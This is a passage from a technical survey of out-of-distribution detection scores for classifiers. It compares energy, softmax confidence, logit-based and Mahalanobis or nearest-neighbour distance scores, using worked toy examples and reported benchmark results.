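MSP, energy and the maximum logit differ in how they treat the logits below the maximum. Raising one of these increases the negative energy, lowers MSP and leaves the maximum logit unchanged. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, point out that the best choice should then depend on whether a network gives higher lower-ranked logits to ID or to OOD inputs. They tested six networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K against six OOD datasets. These are the average FPR95 values, including those for their own score, ATLI:

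| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ATLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 44.0% |
| Average of all six | 58.3% | 54.5% | 56.4% | 47.8% |

Each of the three simple scores beats the other two on one of the networks listed. Their ranking also depends on the metric. MSP had the worst average FPR95 of the three but the best average AUROC, at 0.821 compared with 0.819 for the maximum logit and 0.807 for energy.

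ATLI takes four steps to select which of the other logits to use for each network. It ranks the logits for each input, so "the tenth logit" means the tenth largest for that input, whichever class it belongs to.

1. Create artificial OOD examples. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are feature vectors drawn from the outer, low-probability region of a Gaussian distribution fitted to all the training features.
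2. Measure how well the logit at each rank separates these examples from training images, and keep the best ranks. On ImageNet-1K, Shijo and colleagues kept 100.
3. Standardize each selected logit using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, and reverse its sign if it is higher on average for the artificial examples.
4. Average these values and add the result to the standardized maximum logit.

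Setting up ATLI with 1,000 training images instead of 100,000 raised the average FPR95 by only 0.3 points. But it still needs some training data, unlike MSP, energy and the maximum logit. It also benefits from having many classes, since a ten-class model would give it only nine other ranks to choose from.

LogitGap, the mean gap from the previous section, always subtracts the other logits. Its refined version leaves out the smallest ones, often keeping only the largest 20%, because the logits of very unlikely classes overlap heavily for ID and OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, using the similarity between an image and each class name as a logit. With the ImageNet classes and three OOD datasets, average AUROC was 0.792 for LogitGap, 0.772 for MSP, 0.770 for the maximum logit and 0.748 for energy. FPR95 was at least 75% for all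 four scores.

They also prove that LogitGap's error rate is no higher than MSP's when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet-1K. At such temperatures, as with ODIN, MSP ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the full version of LogitGap. The proof therefore can't explain the gains at ordinary temperatures, so the evidence for LogitGap comes from the experiments.

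### Does energy follow the density of the data?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs of that kind are. If this were true, energy would have a clear justification that MSP lacks. The argument begins with a definition. One can turn any energy function into a density by setting

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs, provided that this total is finite. Taking logs gives −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to an already trained classifier. Since Z is the same for every input, they reason, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by p(x).

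This is correct for the p(x) that the logits define, but that density need not resemble the density of the training data. Making the two match would require training the model for that purpose. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the probability of each label given the input. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues note in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) that shifting all of an input's logits by the same amount doesn't affect an ordinary classifier but changes log p(x).

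Adding the vector (−1, 3) to every row of W in the toy classifier's head adds the same number, −h₁ + 3h₂, to all three logits of an input with features (h₁, h₂). That number is −4 for input a and 2 for input b.

| Input | Original logits | Negative energy | New logits | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (ID) | (4, 0, −4) | 4.02 | (0, −4, −8) | 0.02 |
| b (OOD) | (1, 1, −2) | 1.72 | (3, 3, 0) | 3.72 |

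The probabilities, predictions, MSP and training loss all stay the same, but energy and the maximum logit now rank the OOD input above the ID input. LogitGap doesn't change, because it uses only differences between logits. The training data therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two heads, even though only one gives a useful energy score.

A defender of energy can reply that training would be very unlikely to produce the second head. For one example with features h and a label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for row k is (p_k − 1)h if k = y and p_k h otherwise. The probabilities sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the rows, and plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the rows at its random and usually small starting value. Weight decay, which is often added to training and shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also shrinks this sum. The original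 rows of W sum to (0, 0), while the altered ones sum to (−3, 9). Optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's gradient separately, can change the sum, so the reply is strongest for plain gradient descent with weight decay.

The reply explains why energy usually behaves sensibly, but it doesn't rescue the density claim. The definitions of energy and softmax give

−E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k z_k − (1/K) Σ_k log p_k

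If the rows sum to zero, the first term is the same for every input, and energy depends only on the softmax probabilities. Input a's log probabilities are about −0.02, −4.02 and −8.02, and their average, −4.02, equals its energy. Energy still differs from MSP because it also depends on how small the smaller probabilities are, which can vary a lot even when the largest rounds to 1. Liang and colleagues report that ID and OOD inputs often have similar mean logits, which also suggests that the first term usually contributes little.

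Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of the training data because the loss raises the logit of the correct class. But the loss also lowers the other logits, so the net effect isn't obvious. For a small gradient step applied directly to the logits, the negative energy changes in proportion to p_y − Σ_k p_k², where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This quantity can't be negative when the prediction is already correct. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of examples that the network classifies correctly, but by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, regardless of how common those examples are.

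Far from the data, energy has the same problem as softmax confidence. In Hein and colleagues' proof, the logits of a ReLU network eventually become linear functions of the distance. If the largest logit increases, the negative energy grows without limit. Multiplying b's features by 10 raises its negative energy from 1.72 to 10.69, well above a's 4.02, while its MSP only rises from 0.49 to 0.50. If the negative energy grows without limit and the inputs are unbounded, Z is infinite and the density doesn't exist.

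### What happens when a model is trained to fit the density

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier so that exp(−E) would approximate the density of the data. They called this a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its training objective is

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term is ordinary classifier training, and the second requires sampling. At each step, they generated images from the model's current density, lowered the energy of real training images and raised the energy of the generated ones. To generate an image, they repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that lowered the energy, adding some random noise each time. If the model gives low energy to images unlike the training data, this process tends to find them, and training then raises their energy, a step that cross-entropy training lacks.

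The method was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary Wide ResNet, at 92.9% compared with 95.8%, but it allows a direct test of whether density makes a good OOD score. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The first three rows are from Grathwohl and colleagues, and the last is from Liu and colleagues, who used a different network. CelebA consists of photographs of faces.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
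|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| JEM, MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The density score was worse than MSP from the same JEM on all three datasets. It was also worse than energy from a classifier not trained to fit a density. JEM's density is only an approximation, so a closer one might score better. But Glow, a generative model built to compute densities, had an AUROC of 0.05 against SVHN, which means it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. So if energy works well in ordinary classifiers, it is probably not because it approximates a density.

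Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training data from uniform random noise. Even a perfect density might therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly, because learning to tell photographs from noise doesn't teach a model much about telling one kind of photograph from another.

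### Two classes with opposite logits

With only two classes, the choice between these scores may make no difference. Suppose the two rows of W are exact opposites and there is no bias, so the logits are u and −u. Then

MaxLogit = |u|

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|u|))

−E = |u| + log(1 + exp(−2|u|))

MSP, energy and the maximum logit all increase whenever |u| does, so in this case they rank inputs identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions exactly when each is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that their FPR95 values are then equal too. Comparing the three scores by either metric would therefore show no difference.

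The result depends on the logits being opposites. A single sigmoid output z corresponds to the logits (z, 0) instead. The classifier is equally confident at z = 4 and z = −4, with an MSP of 0.98. Written as opposite logits, (2, −2) and (−2, 2), both inputs have a negative energy of 2.02. Written as (4, 0) and (−4, 0), they have negative energies of 4.02 and 0.02, so all confident negative predictions would score as unfamiliar. If the single output is treated as the only logit, the energy is minus that output.

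### Feature differences that energy can't detect

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines how energy, like other logit-based scores, cannot detect changes along feature directions that affect no logit. These directions make up the head's null space. If the toy encoder produced a third feature and the head gave it zero weight for every class, features (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 50) would both have a negative energy of 4.02, even if no training image had a third feature near 50.

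Energy and raw-logit scores can also miss differences outside the head's null space. Moving the features a distance d orthogonally to the null space changes the logit vector by at least d times the head's smallest nonzero singular value, and by exactly that much in the least sensitive of these directions. If this singular value is small, an OOD input's features can lie far from those of every ID input and still give almost the same energy as one of them.

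Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first adds a linear layer before the head to reduce the number of features, which shrinks or removes the head's own null space. The second adds a term to the training loss that penalizes a small least singular value. They applied both to methods that already train on artificial outliers. On CIFAR-10, a combination of the two lowered the average FPR95 of one such method, VOS, from 33.7% to 28.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best combination lowered the average FPR95 of another method, Dream-OOD, from 39.3% to 36.5%.

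These gains don't show that the null space was the main problem. The added layer is also linear, so if it reduces an encoder's 512 features to 100, at least 412 independent directions in the original features still have no effect on the logits. Removing the head's null space completely didn't always help. When Isaac-Medina and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 features from 128 to 10, the same as the number of classes, VOS's FPR95 rose to 37.6% and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.0%. On the ImageNet subset, the singular-value penalty without the extra layer raised Dream-OOD's FPR95 to about 65%.

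The penalty also affects the overall level of the logits. When there are at least as many features as classes, the smallest of the head's K singular values can't exceed the length of the sum of its rows divided by √K. Raising that value therefore moves the sum away from zero, and the mean logit begins to vary between inputs. How it varies depends on the rest of the training, including the artificial outliers.

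### Training energy with outliers

Since cross-entropy leaves the overall level free, one can train it to separate ID from OOD inputs without changing any prediction. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a trained classifier on its original data together with a set of outliers. They added two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

- for ID images, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- for outliers, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

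The first penalizes ID images with energy above m_in, and the second penalizes outliers with energy below m_out. To create a gap, m_in has to be lower than m_out. The paper's main text swaps the ranges, with m_in chosen from −3, −5 and −7 and m_out from −15 to −27. Its appendix gives the best values for CIFAR-10 as m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, which agree with the equations.

Anyone reimplementing the method from the main text could easily miss this. With the appendix's values, the CIFAR-10 image, with an energy of −11.19, incurs a penalty of 11.81², or about 139. The house number, with an energy of −7.11, would incur a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5, if it were a training outlier. With the two values swapped, both penalties are zero, so fine-tuning would not separate the images.

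The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs from the web, after Liu and colleagues had removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs, or passes through the ID data. They compared the result with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on the same kind of outliers. These are the average FPR95 values over the six OOD datasets:

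| Training data | Energy without fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 58.1% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 13.8% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed classification accuracy, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once. Even after fine-tuning with outliers, the CIFAR-100 model had an FPR95 of 64.8% on resized LSUN images, compared with 21.2% for a Mahalanobis score computed from the network before fine-tuning.

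Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this training would achieve with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let p(ID | x) be the probability that an input x came from the ID data and not from the training outliers. The optimal energy then satisfies

−E(x) = p(ID | x) · (m_out − m_in) − m_out

Adding a constant to all of an input's logits doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so training can adjust the energy freely to minimize the two penalties. One penalty pulls the energy towards m_in with weight p(ID | x), and the other pulls it towards m_out with weight 1 − p(ID | x). Their weighted sum is smallest when the energy equals the weighted average of the two margins. With the CIFAR-10 values, the negative energy is 23 for an input that is certainly ID, 5 for one that is certainly an outlier and 14 for one that is equally likely to be either.

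The ideal fine-tuned energy score therefore ranks inputs exactly as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID images from the training outliers would. It contains no information about which class an input belongs to or how clear the class is. Outlier Exposure has a different optimum, in which MSP also depends on how certain the class is. With ten classes, an image that is 90% likely to be ID, but if so is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, gets an MSP of 0.46. An image that is 60% likely to be ID, and if so clearly belongs to one class, gets 0.64. Outlier Exposure therefore ranks the second image higher, while the fine-tuned energy score ranks the first higher.

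Ignoring the class is the better strategy if the OOD inputs in deployment resemble the training outliers. Otherwise, certainty about the class might provide some protection, because it depends less on which outliers were available. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that energy fine-tuning, Outlier Exposure and a few related methods performed similarly when trained identically, so the large differences in the table may not carry over to other training setups. The binary classifier did about as well as Outlier Exposure when it shared its encoder with an ordinary classifier. Trained alone, it needs only one output and no class labels, but detectors trained without labels performed much worse in their experiments.

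## Scores from distances in feature space

A distance score compares an input's features with those of the training data, and is high when the two are close. Most of these scores work without the classification head, but they differ in what they still take from classification.

### The Mahalanobis score step by step

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis score for classifiers that are already trained. Its basic form has four steps.

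1. Run every training input through the encoder and keep its features h(x_i) and label y_i.
2. Average the features of each class k to get the class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from the deviations of all N training inputs: C = (1/N) Σ_i (h(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(h(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ.
4. For a new input, compute D_k(x) = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k) for every class. The score is −min_k D_k(x).

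D_k is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying by C⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction and corrects for correlations between features.

Suppose an encoder produces two features and there are two classes with four training inputs each. Class A has features (1, −2), (1, 2), (3, −2) and (3, 2), and class B has (−3, −2), (−3, 2), (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The inputs deviate from their class mean by ±1 in the first feature and ±2 in the second, in all combinations, so the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 0. D_k is therefore the squared deviation in the first feature plus a quarter of the squared deviation in the second.

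| Features of new input | D to class A | D to class B | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2.25 | 18.25 | −2.25 |
| (5, 0) | 9 | 49 | −9 |
| (2, 12) | 36 | 52 | −36 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The inputs at (2, 3) and (5, 0) are both 3 units from the mean of class A in ordinary distance. The one at (2, 3) scores higher because the training data vary more in the second feature, so a deviation of 3 there is less unusual.

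### How the distance relates to a softmax head

Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance C. The log density of the features h in class k is then −½ D_k plus a constant, which expands to

log p(h | k) = −½ hᵀC⁻¹h + μ_kᵀC⁻¹h − ½ μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k + constant

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. If π_k is the share of training inputs in class k, then p(k | h) = π_k p(h | k) / Σ_j π_j p(h | j). The term −½ hᵀC⁻¹h and the constant are the same for every class, so they cancel. What remains is a softmax over the logits

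z_k = w_kᵀh + b_k, with w_k = C⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

This has the form of a linear classification head. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel, and the logits would no longer be linear in the features.

The distance keeps the term that the probabilities lose. When all classes are equally common, and up to a constant,

−min_k D_k = 2 max_k z_k − hᵀC⁻¹h

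The Mahalanobis score is therefore twice the maximum logit of this Gaussian classifier, minus the squared size of the features measured in units of their spread. In the example, the logits are 2h₁ − 2 and −2h₁ − 2, leaving out the equal class shares, and neither depends on the second feature. Class A therefore has a probability of 0.9997 at both (2, 3) and (2, 12), and MSP, energy and the maximum logit can't distinguish the two inputs. The Mahalanobis score can, because their squared distances to the nearest class mean are 2.25 and 36.

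Under the Gaussian assumption, the same algebra gives log p(h) = −E(h) − ½ hᵀC⁻¹h + constant, where E is the energy of the Gaussian classifier's logits. The energy score omits the quadratic term, so even in this ideal case it does not follow the density of the features.

The converse does not hold, though, because any class densities of the form g(h) exp(w_kᵀh + b_k) lead to a softmax over linear logits, whatever the shared factor g is. A classifier with a linear head may therefore have features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax head on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But this tests only which mean is nearest, while OOD detection also needs the size of the distance to be meaningful. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with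 Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) statistically tested the features of each class for normality and rejected it.

The score doesn't use the trained head's weights. The class means and covariance define a new head, which may not agree with the trained one. One can add a class later without retraining the network by computing its mean and updating C, as Lee and colleagues did.

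### Early results and the choice of layer

The original method also included two additions. One changes the pixels slightly before scoring, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean. The other computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers and adds them up with weights. Lee and colleagues tested each addition with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs. They reported the share of OOD images detected, which converts to these FPR95 values:

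| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| With changed pixels | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| With both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The basic version, which is what most later papers mean by "Mahalanobis", beat MSP but was well behind ODIN. Most of the improvement comes from the additions, which have settings to tune. For these results, Lee and colleagues tuned them on validation images from the same OOD dataset. They also tried tuning them without OOD data, using adversarial examples, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this raised FPR95 against SVHN from 8.1% to 58.1%, which was still better than ODIN's 87.8% under the same conditions.

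The best layer also depends on the OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues found that in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN images from ID images better than the last features did. Earlier layers retain more detail about the input, while the last ones are specialized for the training classes.

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted separate layer weights for each of several OOD validation datasets. The weights favoured early layers on one medical benchmark, middle layers on another and late layers on ImageNet. They differed even between two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. Weights fitted to one kind of OOD input may therefore be wrong for the kind that turns up in deployment.

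Their alternative, PRISM, avoids such weights. It averages each layer's output over image positions, scales the result to unit length and joins the layers into one long vector. It then finds the main directions in which these vectors vary across the training data. Its score is minus the product of the smallest Mahalanobis distance within those directions and the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. Krumpl and colleagues report the best average AUROC across natural, medical and industrial images with one fixed configuration. A drawback of the product is that if either factor is close to zero, the input looks familiar even when the other is fairly large.

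### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why the score often fails on OOD inputs that resemble the training data. They used a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs, and split the squared distance into contributions along each eigenvector of C. Along the 120 eigenvectors with the largest variance, OOD inputs were on average further from the class means than ID inputs. The remaining eigenvectors showed hardly any difference but contributed a large part of the total, which obscured the difference along the first 120.

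Their solution subtracts a background distance:

RMD_k(x) = D_k(x) − D_0(x)

D_0 is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring their labels. The score, −min_k RMD_k(x), measures how much closer the features are to the nearest class than to the training data as a whole. In directions where the classes have the same mean, the two distances nearly cancel.

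For the example above, the overall mean is (0, 0) and the overall variances are 5 and 4.

| Features | D_0 | Mahalanobis score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 3.05 | −2.25 | 0.8 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | −9 | −4 |
| (2, 12) | 36.8 | −36 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The points (2, 12) and (2, 3) get the same relative score, although the plain distance separated them easily. This is because the overall covariance equals C plus the covariance of the class means. By the Woodbury identity for matrix inverses, the features then affect D_k − D_0 only through differences between the Gaussian classifier's logits. With ten classes, the relative score depends on at most nine numbers, however many features there are. It drops the term that made the distance more informative than the class probabilities, which helps if that term is mostly noise but does harm if OOD inputs are unusual in ways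 unrelated to the classes.

Ren and colleagues report these AUROC values. The DNA data comes from a genomics benchmark, and CLINC is a set of user requests sorted by intent.

| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
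| Trained from scratch | DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| BERT language model, fine-tuned | DNA | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| BERT language model, fine-tuned | CLINC | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

For networks trained from scratch, the relative score did much better than the plain distance but only slightly better than MSP, as one might expect since it depends on the same logit differences as class probabilities. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network mostly removed the relative score's advantage over the plain distance, except on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't distinguish the classes.

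The relative score was also more stable during training. On DNA, the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved as accuracy rose.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance itself. For a ResNet-18 on four near-OOD tests, it reports that this raised the average AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score from 0.688 to 0.798 and also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

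### Scaling features to unit length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) connect another weakness of the Mahalanobis score to the length of the feature vectors. They compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an OOD dataset whose creators removed any images showing ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a vision transformer with only 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

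If the features of a class were Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length. The second network's features came close to this. SwinV2's features varied much more in length, both within and between classes, and their spread also differed considerably from class to class.

A single covariance can't represent classes with different spreads well. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, with variances of 1 and 25. The shared variance is 13. An input 4 units from the mean of the lower-variance class has a squared distance of 16 using that class's own variance, but only about 1.2 using the shared one.

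Müller and Hein found that, with SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors received high scores whether they were ID or OOD. This also explains why the Mahalanobis score sometimes classes plain black or single-colour images as ID, since they activate the network only weakly. Short features on OOD images make them easier to detect with softmax confidence, as Pearce and colleagues argued, but can make them harder to detect with the Mahalanobis score.

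Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |
| Relative, unit-length features | 38.9% |
| Relative | 41.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% |
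| MSP | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.0% |

Scaling features to unit length improved the plain Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a recipe that already gives features of fairly uniform length. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple artificial images and counted a test as failed if the score accepted at least 10% of its images. With SwinV2, the plain score failed ten tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

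These results support the view in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the distance's earlier instability on ImageNet came from the raw features, not the principle behind the score. But discarding length also removes information that helps detect very large inputs. When Hein and colleagues scaled inputs up without limit, softmax confidence approached 1. A ReLU network's features usually grow in proportion to such inputs, so the plain squared distance grows with the square of the scale, and the Mahalanobis score eventually flags them. Unit-length features instead approach a fixed direction, which may be close to a class mean, so the score may not flag these inputs.

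### Using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that ID inputs tend to be close to one class mean and roughly equally far from all the others, while the distances of OOD inputs are more alike. They relate this to the tendency of trained classifiers to gather features tightly around evenly spaced class means. Their score adds the variance of the distances across classes:

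MahaVar(x) = −min_k D_k(x) + α · Var_k[D_k(x)]

They compute the distances from unit-length features and choose the weight α using validation data.

The variance depends only on differences between distances, so the term hᵀC⁻¹h cancels here too. In the two-class example, without scaling to unit length, the variance is 64 at both (2, 3) and (2, 12), 400 at (5, 0) and 0 at (0, 0). The variance therefore adds a comparison between classes, like the one in MSP, to a score that measures absolute distance. With only one class, the variance would always be zero.

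The variance alone was a poor score, with an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet. Combining it with the nearest distance modestly improved on Mahalanobis++. The table shows averages over all OOD datasets, and for ImageNet also over three networks.

| Training data | Mahalanobis++ AUROC | MahaVar AUROC | Mahalanobis++ FPR95 | MahaVar FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.886 | 47.4% | 44.7% |
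| CIFAR-100 | 0.828 | 0.838 | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 49.6% | 45.6% |

On ImageNet, AUROC rose by about 0.012 with a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer but by only 0.003 with a vision transformer. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to the vision transformer's 768 features, which are too few for 1,000 class means to be equally far apart. The best α was between 0.05 and 0.1. For the ResNet-50, raising α to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on the validation data from 0.928 to 0.893. Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD images from a dataset that also supplied one of the five ImageNet tests, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of OOD input.

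### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new input directly with individual training inputs. Their score takes three steps.

1. Compute the features of every training input, scale them to unit length and store them.
2. Scale the new input's features to unit length and measure their ordinary Euclidean distance to each stored vector.
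3. Sort the distances. The score is minus the k-th smallest.

The k-nearest-neighbor score requires no labels, class means or covariance. Using k above 1 makes it less sensitive to a single odd training input. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that the score performed poorly on an ordinary classifier unless they scaled the features to unit length.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 57.7% for MSP. Which of the two distance scores did better depended on the dataset. On SVHN, which contains house numbers, FPR95 was 9.2% for the Mahalanobis score and 28.0% for the nearest-neighbour score, but on Places365, which contains scenes, it was 83.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 47.8% for the nearest-neighbour score.

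The encoder's training method affected the results more than the choice between these two scores. Sun and colleagues also trained a network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of inputs from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. This loss uses labels but no classification head. Average FPR95 fell to 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a Mahalanobis score on the same features.

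Later comparisons don't show a consistent winner. In Müller and Hein's tests on ImageNet, nearest neighbours did worse on average than even the plain Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, Kim and Yoon measured a higher AUROC for nearest neighbours (0.918) than for Mahalanobis++ (0.908) or MahaVar (0.911).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. For unit-length vectors u and v,

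‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Sorting training features by distance is therefore the same as sorting them by cosine, so the nearest-neighbour score is already a cosine score. Another option is the largest cosine between the features and any class mean, or any row of the head's weight matrix W. For the toy classifier from the first section, whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the largest cosine is 1 for input a, with features (4, 0), and 0.71 for input b, with features (1, 1). Multiplying either feature vector by a positive number does not change its cosines. Unlike Mahalanobis++, a cosine score does not account for how much the training features vary in each direction.

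Techapanurak and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), train a network that computes class probabilities from scaled cosines instead of ordinary logits. The method has no settings that need tuning on OOD data, but it isn't post-hoc because the network has to be trained this way from the start. It also loses a little classification accuracy, so they suggest using a standard network to classify the inputs that the detector accepts.

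### Estimating the covariance and storing features

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features, the number in a ResNet-50, has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With N training inputs and K classes, the deviations from the class means span at most N − K dimensions. With 1,000 training images in ten classes, the matrix would therefore have no variance in at least 1,058 directions and no inverse. Sharing one covariance among all classes makes a non-invertible matrix less likely. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a separate covariance estimated for each class would not be invertible.

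*Igeood* (2022) notes that even the shared matrix often isn't full rank and that implementations then use the pseudo-inverse. This avoids a numerical error, but the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to every direction in which the training features never varied. An OOD input could differ enormously from all training inputs in such a direction without its score changing. Directions with very small but nonzero variance get too much weight instead. If the variance is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of C, which limits the weight of these directions and keeps those with zero variance in the score.

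The nearest-neighbour score doesn't require inverting a matrix, but it does require storing all the training features. For a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that is about 2.6 billion numbers, or 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. The class means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score need about 25 megabytes. For a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score needs about 102 megabytes and the Mahalanobis score about 1 megabyte. According to Sun and colleagues, search time is less of an obstacle because approximate methods can search billions of stored vectors in milliseconds.

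### What each score needs from classification

Distances can be useful even when an encoder has no classification head. Ren and colleagues used CLIP's features without any training on CIFAR-10, and needed the CIFAR-10 labels only to compute class means. The relative score reached an AUROC of 0.912 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.897 from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They couldn't compute MSP for comparison because it requires a classification head.

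Even the labels are sometimes unnecessary. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class means with one overall mean and found that this detected OOD inputs as well as Lee and colleagues' version. Their score is based on the same background distance D_0 that Ren and colleagues subtract. The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi mainly studied far-OOD inputs, which can be distant from the training data as a whole. A near-OOD input may lie between classes, like (0, 0) in the example, where D_0 is zero and the input looks perfectly typical.

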